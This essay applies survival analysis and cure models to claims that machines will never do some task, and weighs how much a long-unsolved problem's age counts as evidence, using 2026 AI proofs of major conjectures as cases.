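| Refuted | A machine has done the task, in a demonstration that others can check | No machine will ever beat the world chess champion |
| Proved | A theorem covers the claim, and its bridge premise is well supported | No program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop |
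| Dated and survived | The deadline passed without a success | No single system will manage more than four of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2025 |
| Open | A success would refute the claim, but there has been none | No machine will ever settle P versus NP |
| Untestable | Nothing that anybody could observe would refute it | No machine will ever play chess with real understanding |

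A claim with a deadline stays open until that date, and if it survives, it permanently counts as held. A claim without a deadline stays open until there is a demonstration or a proof, so a sceptic who wants credit for being right should set a deadline.

The record of each claim should include its exact words and the date it was made. An open claim also needs the date it was last checked, and a refuted claim needs the date of the first demonstration, which may be much earlier than the date anyone conceded. In 1920 the *New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for supposing that a rocket could work in a vacuum. It printed a retraction in July 1969, when rockets had been firing in space for more than a decade. Dating the refutation by the retraction would therefore make the claim seem to have held for more than a decade longer than it did.

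### Ten claims and a survival curve

Doctors have the same problem when they measure how long patients live after an operation. Some patients are still alive and others have moved away, so the doctors know only that each of these lived at least a certain number of months. Statisticians call the records of such patients censored. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, worked out how to use complete and censored records together. They called the event of interest a death and the end of observation for any other reason a loss. A "death" could be the failure of an object, and one of their examples was a vacuum tube broken before it could burn out.

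In survival analysis terms, a refuted impossibility claim counts as a death, and a claim that is still open counts as a loss at its current age. In an invented list of ten claims, machines refuted five after 3, 5, 8, 15 and 30 years, and the other five are still open after 2, 4, 10, 20 and 40 years.

By a plain count, half the claims have held, but this gives a claim made two years ago as much credit as one that has stood for forty. Leaving out the open claims is worse, because every remaining claim has failed. Kaplan and Meier give an example in which about 13 per cent of the items survive for two years. Leaving out the items whose observation ended before they failed would have cut the estimate to under 2 per cent, which they call absurd.

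Their method goes through the refutations in order of how old each claim was when it was refuted. At each refutation, it counts the claims that were still standing and under observation just before, and calculates the share that survived. It then multiplies these shares together.

| Age at refutation | Claims under observation just before | Share that survived | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
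| 3 years | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 5 years | 7 | 6/7 | 76% |
| 8 years | 6 | 5/6 | 63% |
| 15 years | 4 | 3/4 | 48% |
| 30 years | 2 | 1/2 | 24% |

Each open claim counts as a survivor up to its present age, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure. The two-year-old claim drops out before the refutation at three years, so nine claims remain at that point. By five years the refuted claim and the four-year-old one have also dropped out, leaving seven. Calculated this way, about 24 per cent of claims like these survive past 30 years, less than half the share given by the plain count.

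The 24 per cent is very uncertain, because the last factor is based on two claims. If the one that was refuted after 30 years were still open, the estimate would be 48 per cent. If somebody refuted the forty-year-old claim tomorrow, the curve would drop to zero. Kaplan and Meier's formula gives a sampling error of about 19 percentage points for this list, and about three quarters of the variance comes from the last factor. A standard 95 per cent interval runs from 1 to 62 per cent.

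The list has no data on survival beyond 40 years, because nobody has followed any of its claims for longer. Suppose that 50 per cent of the items in a test fail on the first day and the rest are still working when the test ends on day 1,000. Kaplan and Meier would report that 50 per cent survive for 1,000 days, and would consider it wrong to say that 50 per cent survive for ever.

### "Never" and "not yet"

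Sceptics want to know about "for ever", though. Suppose that machines will never refute a share *p* of the claims on a list and will sooner or later refute all the others. The share still standing after *t* years is then

S(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)S₀(*t*),

where S₀(*t*) is the share of the refutable claims that are still standing at that time. As the years pass, S₀ falls to zero and the whole curve levels off at *p*. If somebody could see the level stretch, they could read *p* from its height.

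This is called a cure model, because medical statisticians use it to estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to a 1949 paper by Boag, who had followed 121 women with breast cancer. The survival curve for these women flattens at about 30 per cent. Hardly any of them died after 90 months, but one died at 120.6 months, so a doctor could have been wrong to tell a woman who had survived 90 months that she was cured. Maller and colleagues call such a plateau "suggestive but not definitive evidence" that some patients are cured, partly because a curve can stop short of zero by chance even when nobody is cured.

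In the 1990s Ross Maller and Xian Zhou established that the height of the plateau can be trusted when follow-up lasts at least as long as the slowest case takes to occur. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for the estimate to settle on the right value as the sample grows. When the condition fails, a late survivor may be cured or may not have relapsed yet, and the data look the same either way, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*. They illustrate this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The full curve ends in a long flat stretch, but when they cut the data off after one year, the curve is still falling and there is no plateau to measure.

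A slow enough process also produces something that looks like a plateau. Suppose that 70 per cent of the claims on a list belong to a group in which machines refute half of the remaining claims every seven years. The other 30 per cent might be claims that no machine will ever refute, or machines might refute half of those remaining every 200 years.

| Years since people made the claims | Standing, if 30% are never refuted | Standing, if that 30% fall very slowly |
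|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 38% |
| 40 | 31% | 27% |
| 200 | 30% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1% |

After 40 years the curves for the two columns are only four points apart, even though nearly a third of the sceptics' claims stand for ever in one column and none do in the other. Detecting a gap that small despite ordinary sampling error would require around 500 separate claims, all at least 40 years old, and the oldest claims about electronic computers are not yet 80 years old.

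Statisticians have tests for whether follow-up has been long enough, and one of Maller and Zhou's is simple enough to try on the ten invented claims. The last refutation came at 30 years and the longest record runs to 40, so the list ends with ten quiet years. The test looks at an equal stretch before the quiet began, from 20 to 30 years, and counts the refutations there. If there were many, ten years without any would be surprising, and one could suspect that the refutable claims had run out. There was one. With *n* claims on the list and *N* refutations in that stretch, the test statistic is

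(1 − *N*/*n*)ⁿ = (1 − 1/10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

and it has to be below 0.05 before anyone may call the follow-up sufficient. This list would have needed three refutations in that decade. Even a pass would not be very reassuring, since Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that this version of the test passes inadequate data too often. Judging by eye is no safer. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that it can lead people to overestimate the share of patients who are cured.

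Some researchers get round the problem by assumption. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can observe that an event will never happen, and makes the common assumption that a patient who passes a certain threshold is cured. That is reasonable for some cancers, but it is hard to see where to set the threshold for claims about machines. In 1965 Dreyfus called translating ordinary language in context totally intractable for digital computers. By a strict standard of translation, his claim still stood in 2015, so with a fifty-year threshold we would have counted it as true a few years before language models refuted it.

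The statistician Vern Farewell worked on cure models in the early 1980s and soon had doubts about how people would use them. He subtitled his 1986 paper, *Mixture models in survival analysis*, "Are they worth the risk?" Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, cite it for the warning that nobody should use the model indiscriminately. They want good biological as well as statistical evidence that some patients cannot relapse. Their own example, tonsil cancer, has biological evidence because radiation cures the patient if it kills every cancer cell. The nearest equivalent for an impossibility claim is a theorem or a physical law. A list that includes the halting theorem certainly has a *p* above zero, but we know that from the theorem, not from the curve. It makes sense to remove the proved claims first and ask about *p* among the rest, where no such evidence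 exists.

The curve does put an upper limit on *p*, because S(*t*) is *p* plus something that cannot be negative. If 24 per cent of claims survive past 30 years, then at most 24 per cent are never refuted, give or take the (large) sampling error. The share of claims that are actually true is at most *p*, because a false claim may also escape refutation if nobody ever builds the machine. The asymmetry that holds for a single claim therefore holds for a list too. With enough old claims, a list could show that few impossibility claims of some kind are true, but it could never show that many are, however high the curve is, because the claims not yet refuted might all be refuted later.

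### What spoils the estimate

Untestable claims distort the estimate most, because they count as survivors at every step. Suppose the ten invented claims are joined by three fifty-year-old claims that machines lack "real" understanding. The factors become 11/12, 9/10, 8/9, 6/7 and 4/5, and the share surviving past 30 years rises from 24 to 50 per cent. The curve also gains a long plateau that looks like a group of true claims but consists mostly of claims that nothing could refute. Untestable claims therefore belong in a separate category, outside the calculation.

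Retelling changes claims too. People turned Dreyfus's remark about the chess programs of 1965 into a claim that computers would never play chess. The retold version is listed as refuted after two years, although the original was not an impossibility claim. Rewording can also make a claim appear to have held. If "no machine will translate ordinary language" becomes, after successive improvements, "no machine will translate it as a poet would", a careless compiler may enter the newest wording under the oldest date and record a claim that has held for sixty years. Treating each wording as a separate claim with its own starting date avoids these errors.

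Even when a claim's wording is fixed, the date of its refutation can depend on the standard used. In 2011 a machine beat the best human players at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, which is full of puns and riddles, and by 2014 machines could translate most passages understandably. If those successes count, Dreyfus's claim about riddles and translation lasted less than fifty years. A stricter judge might not consider it refuted until the arrival of language models, nearly sixty years after he made it.

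Then there is the matter of what to count. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an August 2026 collection of failed dated forecasts, has 44 entries from 30 people, among them six from Elon Musk and three from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a companion list Keenable allows one forecast per person and gets 29. The choice alters more than the total. Forecasts made since 2016 are 48 per cent of the longer list and 41 per cent of the shorter one. (Neither list gives any idea how often forecasters are wrong, since a forecast had to fail to get in.)

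Counting repeats of an impossibility claim separately can distort the estimate. Suppose the sceptic whose claim lasted three years had published it four times that year. Entering all four changes the first factor from 8/9 to 8/12 and lowers the final estimate from 24 to 18 per cent. One demonstration refuted all four, so they carry no more information than one, but the formula for sampling error assumes independent claims, so it would overstate the precision. The same problem arises when different people repeat a claim. A compiler can avoid it by keeping one entry for each distinct task and standard, dated from the first time anyone made the claim.

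The last problem, which even a perfect record would not fix, is that Kaplan and Meier's method assumes a claim's chances do not depend on when it was made. They wrote that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". In their example, surgeons changed their technique five years before the analysis. Nobody who had the new operation has been followed for longer than five years, so the curve beyond five years describes the old operation. On the invented list, the factors for 15 and 30 years come entirely from claims made at least 15 years ago. Applying them to a claim from 2024 assumes that it will have the same chance of being refuted in its fifteenth year as the older claims had in theirs.

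New claims may survive for a shorter or longer time than old ones. Machines are improving faster than they used to, which should shorten the lives of new claims. But sceptics can see what machines already do, so the claims they make now may be about harder tasks. Kaplan and Meier suggest splitting the sample by starting date and comparing the curves. That would be worth doing with several hundred claims, but with ten it would leave two or three in each group.

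A compiler's choice of sources can also bias the list. Books about foolish predictions collect claims that failed, while sceptics' current writings contain mostly claims that are still standing, because sceptics stop repeating the refuted ones. A better method is to take every impossibility claim from a source written before anyone knew how the claims would turn out, such as all the volumes of one journal from the 1970s, and then look up what happened to each.

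### How existing tallies handled their cases

The best-known collection of judgements on AI predictions, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), counts every falsifiable statement about the future of AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. Its database contains 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, but its statistics cover only the 95 that gave a timeline for developing AI. The paper covers the impossibility claims in case studies instead.

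Armstrong and colleagues tried to extract testable predictions from philosophical arguments that contained none. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued, much as Penrose did later, that no machine could equal a mind because a machine cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence. Armstrong and colleagues thought this put no limit on what a machine could do, but they extracted the weaker prediction that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. They warned against choosing the version that suits one's own side, and accepted that the original author might disown the result. This is a fair way to get something testable out of a vague text, but the test then applies only to the new prediction. An AI that handled self-reference easily would not refute Lucas's own claim.

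Searle's Chinese room argument has been read as making three predictions: that progress in the philosophy of understanding might help people design better AI, that the symbolic AI of Searle's day would not succeed, and that a project using brain-like components would do better than an otherwise equal one that copied only the mind's functions. The first two were judged correct, and it was considered too early to judge the third.

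One of those verdicts breaks the rule about undated claims. "Symbolic AI will not succeed" has no deadline and no proof, and their evidence for it was that the field had moved to other methods, which does not show that symbolic AI cannot succeed. By the coding above, this prediction was open in 2014 and still is, although it has a good deal of support. Their judgement of Dreyfus was more careful. They found his 1965 paper astonishingly perceptive about the difficulties ahead but faulted him for pushing his conclusions too far, citing machines that could already play chess, translate and answer quiz questions. A single code could not express that judgement, so a compiler would have to split his paper into separate claims and enter them in several categories.

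They split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them. Of 531 gradings, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and in 11 per cent the volunteer could not classify the statement. An assessment that Kurzweil had commissioned counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent. The programmer Dan Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, says he checked the predictions behind that 86 per cent figure and found only 7 per cent of them accurate. Graders differed this much even on predictions with a date, which ought to be easy to grade, so a compiler of impossibility claims should have at least two people code each claim separately and publish how often they disagree.

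Luu's main subject is Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry. Most of the forecasts are about business, and some are about whether AI will keep improving. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent the next year. Luu concedes that somebody could still say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, which is the usual defence of a forecast without a date.

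Luu left out claims that nothing could falsify and claims that would be settled only later. That is sensible for dated forecasts, as long as the tally includes every one whose date has passed. But an undated impossibility claim can be settled only by a proof or a refutation. Without proofs, sceptics would appear wrong every time in a tally of settled claims, even if nine out of ten of their claims were true.

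In 2026, davegoldblatt posted a much larger tally, of claims by Gary Marcus. Two AI models scored 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts against evidence up to March of that year and found him right more often than wrong, especially in specific technical criticisms. This tally and Luu's verdict on Zitron don't show whether sceptics as a class do well or badly. A criticism of how an existing system fails, like Dreyfus's claims about the chess programs of 1965, stays correct after a better system replaces it, so it is little evidence of how claims that AI will "never" do something turn out. Marcus must also have repeated himself a great deal across 474 posts.

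The yearly State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, each of which covers about twelve months. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It can publish a success rate (48 per cent, or 57 with half marks for the partial ones) because every forecast falls due. None of these tallies gives a success rate for undated impossibility claims, and none could, because those claims never fall due. Somebody could instead publish a survival curve, showing the share of claims still unrefuted as time passes.

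### Using the rate on a new claim

Suppose a good list did exist and its curve looked like the invented one. A new claim that no machine will ever do something, if it resembled those on the list, would have about a 24 per cent chance of still standing in 30 years. A claim that had already stood for ten years would have a better chance, because it would be past the ages at which many others were refuted. Its chance of still standing after the refutations at 30 years would be the product of the remaining factors, 3/4 × 1/2, or about 38 per cent. Someone deciding whether to train for a job that machines supposedly cannot do could use figures like these, because what matters for a career is how long the claim lasts.

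They are much less help with whether the claim is true. The curve gives an upper limit, so someone who knew only that the claim came from this list should give it at most a 24 per cent chance of being true. But people nearly always know more than that, and what they know affects which list they should use. Armstrong and colleagues observed that forecasters who group cases this way rarely justify the grouping. The compiler's choice of group may affect the estimate more than anything in the data. For example, a claim that no machine will ever compose a great symphony could go with claims about games, most of which machines have refuted, or with claims about art, where judges still disagree.

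The grounds for a claim matter too. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Nicholas Carlini, 2025) discusses the old comparison between AI research and trying to reach the moon by building taller towers. Carlini writes that physical laws explain why towers and hot-air balloons cannot get there, but that no such law exists for language models, only a series of arguments that there is some line they cannot cross. When a claim rests on an argument of that sort, the failure of earlier ones is fair evidence against it. But a thousand refuted claims about chess, poetry and mathematics would not make a claim that rests on the speed of light any less likely to be true.

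## How much weight a long-unsolved challenge carries

How long a task has gone undone is weak evidence on its own, though sceptics often cite it. A problem's age raises the detection chance, *q*, only through the attempts people made in that time and the tools they used. If a journal printed a puzzle in 1926 and nobody has looked at it since, its *q* is still close to zero after a hundred years.

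Suppose two problems have both been unsolved for fifty years. Three people have seriously tried to solve the first and two hundred the second, and each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success if the problem was solvable. Then *q*, the chance that at least one attempt would have solved a solvable problem, is 3 per cent for the first and 87 per cent for the second. Someone who started at even odds that each problem was solvable should now give a 51 per cent probability that the first is unsolvable, and 88 per cent for the second.

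### Who had tried, and with what

In May 2026, six months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on it, even though it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told him that nothing was happening and that he didn't expect anything to happen. James Maynard of Oxford said he had no good idea how to start.

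This neglect is still some evidence of difficulty. Number theorists had left the problem alone because they could not see how to approach it. That suggests the methods they knew were too weak, but it is much less informative about methods they did not know.

Other problems stay unsolved for a long time because they are dull or obscure, as many of the Erdős problems were. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao describes AI models as "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", a tedious job that people don't want. He also warns of "a big sea of unreported failures". Publishing those failures would provide useful evidence about the problems that remain.

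Even a large number of attempts can be worthless as evidence. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch discusses barrier results, which are theorems that a given technique cannot solve a given problem. One of them concerns P versus NP. Many arguments about algorithms would still work if every program could consult the same imaginary helper, called an oracle, that answers certain questions instantly. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so no argument of this kind can settle the question. A thousand attempts that used only such arguments had no chance of success, so they add nothing to *q*. Because the barrier explains why they failed, their failure is weaker evidence about whether a different technique would work.

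### Gott's rule and two rivals

A forecast based on a problem's age requires an assumption about the problem's hazard, the chance per year that somebody solves it if it is still open. Three simple assumptions give very different forecasts.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the first in 1993. If there is nothing special about the moment at which we look at something, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifetime. There is then a 50 per cent chance that it falls in the first half, with more time ahead than behind. In general, something that has lasted *T* years will last at least another *t* years with probability

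*T*/(*T* + *t*).

A problem that has been open for 50 years therefore has a 50 per cent chance of staying open for 50 more.

The same formula follows if the hazard is constant but unknown and we start by treating every possible value as equally likely. If a problem has stayed open for a long time, that then suggests its hazard is low. This is Laplace's uniform prior again, and it also gives zero probability to a problem staying open forever.

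Gott's rule is reasonable for someone who knows only a problem's age. Gasarch's forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture show how naturally people follow it. Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002, and it concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof within 5 years, in 2016 within 10, and in January 2026 within 10 to 20. The conjecture was 4, 14 and 24 years old at the time of these forecasts, so his estimates lengthened roughly in line with the rule. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

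The second assumption is a constant, known hazard. With a hazard *h*, the chance of lasting *t* more years is e^(−*ht*), so a hazard of 2 per cent a year gives a 37 per cent chance of lasting 50 more years. That chance is the same however long the problem has already gone unsolved. The assumption would be right if people worked equally hard every year, with equally good methods, and learned nothing from their failures, like someone who buys one lottery ticket a week.

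If tools improve, or partial results accumulate, the hazard rises. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and doubles every five years. Adding it up over 20 years gives

0.01 × (5/ln 2) × (2⁴ − 1) ≈ 1.08,

and e^(−1.08) is about 0.34. The problem has a 34 per cent chance of lasting those 20 years, against 82 per cent if the hazard had stayed at 1 per cent.

| Chance that a 50-year-old problem stays open for | 10 more years | 20 more years | 50 more years |
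|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 83% | 71% | 50% |
| Constant hazard of 2% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| Constant hazard of 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 1% now, doubling every five years | 81% | 34% | practically 0% |

Over ten years the four rows nearly agree, so a decade without a solution does little to show which is right. The last row also can't hold forever. After 50 years of doubling, the average wait for a solution would be about five weeks, which is hard to believe of any problem that had gone unsolved that long.

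The assumptions also imply different chances that the problem would have been solved already. If the hazard has always been 1 per cent a year, a 50-year-old problem had a 39 per cent chance of being solved by now, so its survival is some evidence that it can't be solved. If the hazard reached 1 per cent only after doubling every five years, *q* for all the earlier years combined is about 7 per cent, and it would be no higher for a thousand-year-old problem.

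### How long conjectures have stayed open

Two groups have tried to measure the hazard for mathematical conjectures, both using lists from Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, started with about 160 conjectures and could date 144, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in step with the world's population. They therefore simulated lists in which conjectures appeared at that growing rate and were solved after random waiting times, and looked for the waiting times that best reproduced the real list. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, which means an average wait of 100 years, fitted reasonably well.

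Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, applies the Kaplan–Meier method to conjectures that the group collected in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The survival curve closely fits a constant chance of being resolved of about 0.6 per cent a year, which gives a half-life of 117 years. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies a half-life of 69 years, so the estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 although both draw on the same encyclopedia.

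Neither figure is very reliable. Conjectures proved within a few years seldom become famous enough for a list, which makes the measured hazard too low. Bergal notes that people may also forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make it too high. Hisano and Sornette found that three other distributions of waiting times fitted their data about as well as a constant hazard. One was the lognormal, whose hazard eventually falls with age, so their data could not show whether the oldest unsolved conjectures are harder than the rest or remain unsolved by chance.

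They nevertheless offered a "best guess" of 41 per cent for the chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland had estimated about 50 per cent in *New Scientist*, based on 18 problems, all already solved. The 41 per cent matches a hazard of 1 per cent a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 most of those years had passed without a solution. With a constant hazard, the probability depends only on the remaining twelve years and is 11 per cent. It is 13 per cent if the hazard grows by 2 per cent a year with the number of mathematicians.

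### What 2026 did to the constant rate

At the start of 2026, six of the seven Millennium problems were open. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* how OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If each of the six had a 1 per cent chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more being solved in the same year was about 1 in 700.

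Less famous problems were solved even faster. At 1 per cent a year, we would expect 0.17 solutions to Epoch AI's 68 open conjectures in three months, but there were 17. Those conjectures may be easier than the ones on Wikipedia, but hardly a hundred times easier.

So a constant rate estimated from the past does not describe 2026, and a year of data is not enough to determine what should replace it. The hazard may keep rising, or it may have jumped once because a new tool quickly solved the problems within its reach, in which case the rest could stand until the next tool arrives. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried before October, and the other 94 per cent are on average harder than the original list.

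Forecasters did not expect the jump. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

### Three problems, 17 to 167 years old

Bernhard Riemann made a few brief attempts to prove his hypothesis in 1859, then put it aside. David Hilbert included it in his list of problems for the twentieth century, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for it in 2000. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had made progress on a related problem. By October, AI had shown that the zeros of Riemann's function lie within 3/8 of the line on which the hypothesis places them. Levent Alpöge's proof with Claude followed on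 20 November, about three months after the reported failure.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. According to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

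In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, nobody could have found this proof in the problem's first century or so. The lack of a proof in those years is evidence about the mathematics of the time, but hardly any about what a mathematician with Claude could do in 2026.

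The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was only 17 years old. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. They conjectured, roughly, that if a polynomial in yes-or-no variables has degree *d*, always takes values between 0 and 1, and varies appreciably, then some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data.

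Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes experts and graduate students who built research programmes around the conjecture. An attempted proof published in 2019 turned out to be wrong, and others proved special cases as late as August 2026. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found with an internal Claude model, with an influence of about 1/*d*⁶. The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have understood it.

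Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture wasn't among OpenAI's October results. He assumed that the company must have tried it, and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved. That was a sensible inference from an assumed failure, but it didn't hold for long, since Physical Superintelligence told him of its proof several weeks before announcing it. He also thinks that people would very likely have proved the conjecture within some more years. The special cases suggest that its chance of being solved in any given year was already rising before AI systems arrived.

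The invariant subspace problem dates from the middle of the twentieth century. A Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, with lengths and angles, and a bounded operator is a linear transformation of it that stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor. The question was whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Mathematicians proved this for large families of operators. In the 1970s and 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built counterexamples, but on Banach spaces, which need not have angles. In 2023 Enflo posted a preprint arguing that the answer was yes for Hilbert spaces.

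The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper with a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted it and that the formal statement does concern Hilbert spaces. Attempts to prove a yes had failed because the answer was no, whereas the failure to find a counterexample did come from weak tools. A reader in 2025 could not have told these two kinds of failure apart by counting the years the problem had been open.

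These three problems were solved within about a month of one another, although one was nearly ten times as old as another. The timing is much easier to explain by a new tool than by the problems' ages.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

P versus NP was 55 years old and still open on 3 December 2026. Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP and had seen the same results that autumn, but they drew opposite conclusions about how soon a proof will come.

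The result closest to P versus NP was the proof of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains it with two quantities that one can compute from an *n* × *n* table of numbers. For the permanent, one takes every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up all the products. The determinant is the same except that half of the products get a minus sign. The minus signs make it easy to compute, by a method that students learn. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications yields the permanent. Anthropic's paper proves that the number of steps must be at least

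2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* > 0 and large *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so the proof leaves a wide gap, but it settles Valiant's question.

The next day OpenAI proved that the exponent in the running time for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4. Mathematicians had been lowering the best known exponent since the late 1960s, and many were confident that the true value was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the proof that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent even more shocking than the number, because he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than one of P ≠ NP. He now felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

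Eight days later Fortnow advised readers of Computational Complexity not to expect a solution soon. He wrote that there are no good approaches, and that using language models on the problem is like getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A proof has to rule out, among other algorithms, every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks nobody understands computation well enough to do that.

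A reader called Patrick objected in the comments that somebody could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, since a proof has to rule out every other arrangement. Johannes Kepler posed it in 1611, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998. Patrick added that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow's confidence amounts to confidence that people would fail for centuries.

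Patrick is right that having to cover infinitely many cases is no special obstacle. The proof of VP ≠ VNP also rules out every short sequence of steps, and AI found it. But those steps can only add and multiply, whereas an ordinary algorithm can do anything with its data. Nobody has shown that the new methods work for ordinary algorithms too, so Fortnow's remark about missing approaches is his better argument.

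Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how the hazard, the chance of a solution in a given year, is changing. If it stays at 1 per cent, P versus NP has a 78 per cent chance of remaining open for another 25 years. Gott's rule puts that chance at 69 per cent. If the hazard is 1 per cent now but doubles every five years, the chance falls to 11 per cent. Fortnow's forecast is reasonable if the tools that solved the other problems do not help with this one, and Aaronson's is reasonable if they do. The 55 years of human failure are little evidence either way. The autumn's results favour Aaronson, but not by enough to justify much confidence about when a proof will come.

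### The trophy and the suitcase

When used as evidence, challenges set for AI have the same weakness. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a person knows that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Terry Winograd used a similar pair of sentences in 1972 to show how much a program must know about the world to understand language. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such pairs, the Winograd schemas, as a better test than Turing's.

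In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 per cent of the preliminary questions right. Three years later, language models were answering about 90 per cent of the Winograd schemas correctly, close to the human score. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 paper by Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others, accepted that machines had passed the test, but not that they had common sense.

Counting from Winograd's example, the problem had gone unsolved for 47 years. But the kind of model that solved it, a large transformer trained on great quantities of text, had existed for only about a year. Nearly all the earlier failed attempts used hand-written rules or much smaller statistical models, so they were good evidence about the limits of those methods but poor evidence about what machines in general can do.

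No machine has solved P versus NP. The problem is 55 years old, but no AI system was solving open problems largely by itself until about January 2026, so machines with any real chance of solving it have been failing for less than a year. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much effort has gone into trying to solve it with AI.

### When decades of failure count

A problem that has resisted decades of determined work may still be solvable. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since the 1960s engineers have computed it with the fast Fourier transform, which needs about *N* log *N* steps for *N* measurements. It is among the most widely used algorithms, and a faster one would have made its inventor famous. Sixty years without any improvement in that formula looked like good evidence that none was possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published a very slight improvement,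 and in November it cut the number of basic linear operations to roughly *N* times the square root of log *N*. It also proved that no method can do substantially better.

People have searched for more than a century for a zero of Riemann's function off the predicted line, and have found none among the trillions of zeros they have checked by computer. They are right to conclude that there probably isn't one. Their search could have found a counterexample anywhere in the range it covered, whereas people looking for a faster Fourier transform could only try the ideas that occurred to them.

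Long failure to solve a challenge is strong evidence that it is impossible when the same people, using the same tools, have solved other problems of about the same difficulty. If they have solved none, their failure mostly reflects the limits of the tools, and it makes sense to restart the count of unsolved years whenever a much better tool appears.

P versus NP could provide such evidence within a few years. Suppose that AI systems prove most of the other conjectured limits on algorithms, that their owners publish how much computing they use on P versus NP, and that the problem is still open in 2032. The six years from 2026 to 2032 would then be better evidence for Fortnow's view than the 55 years before them.
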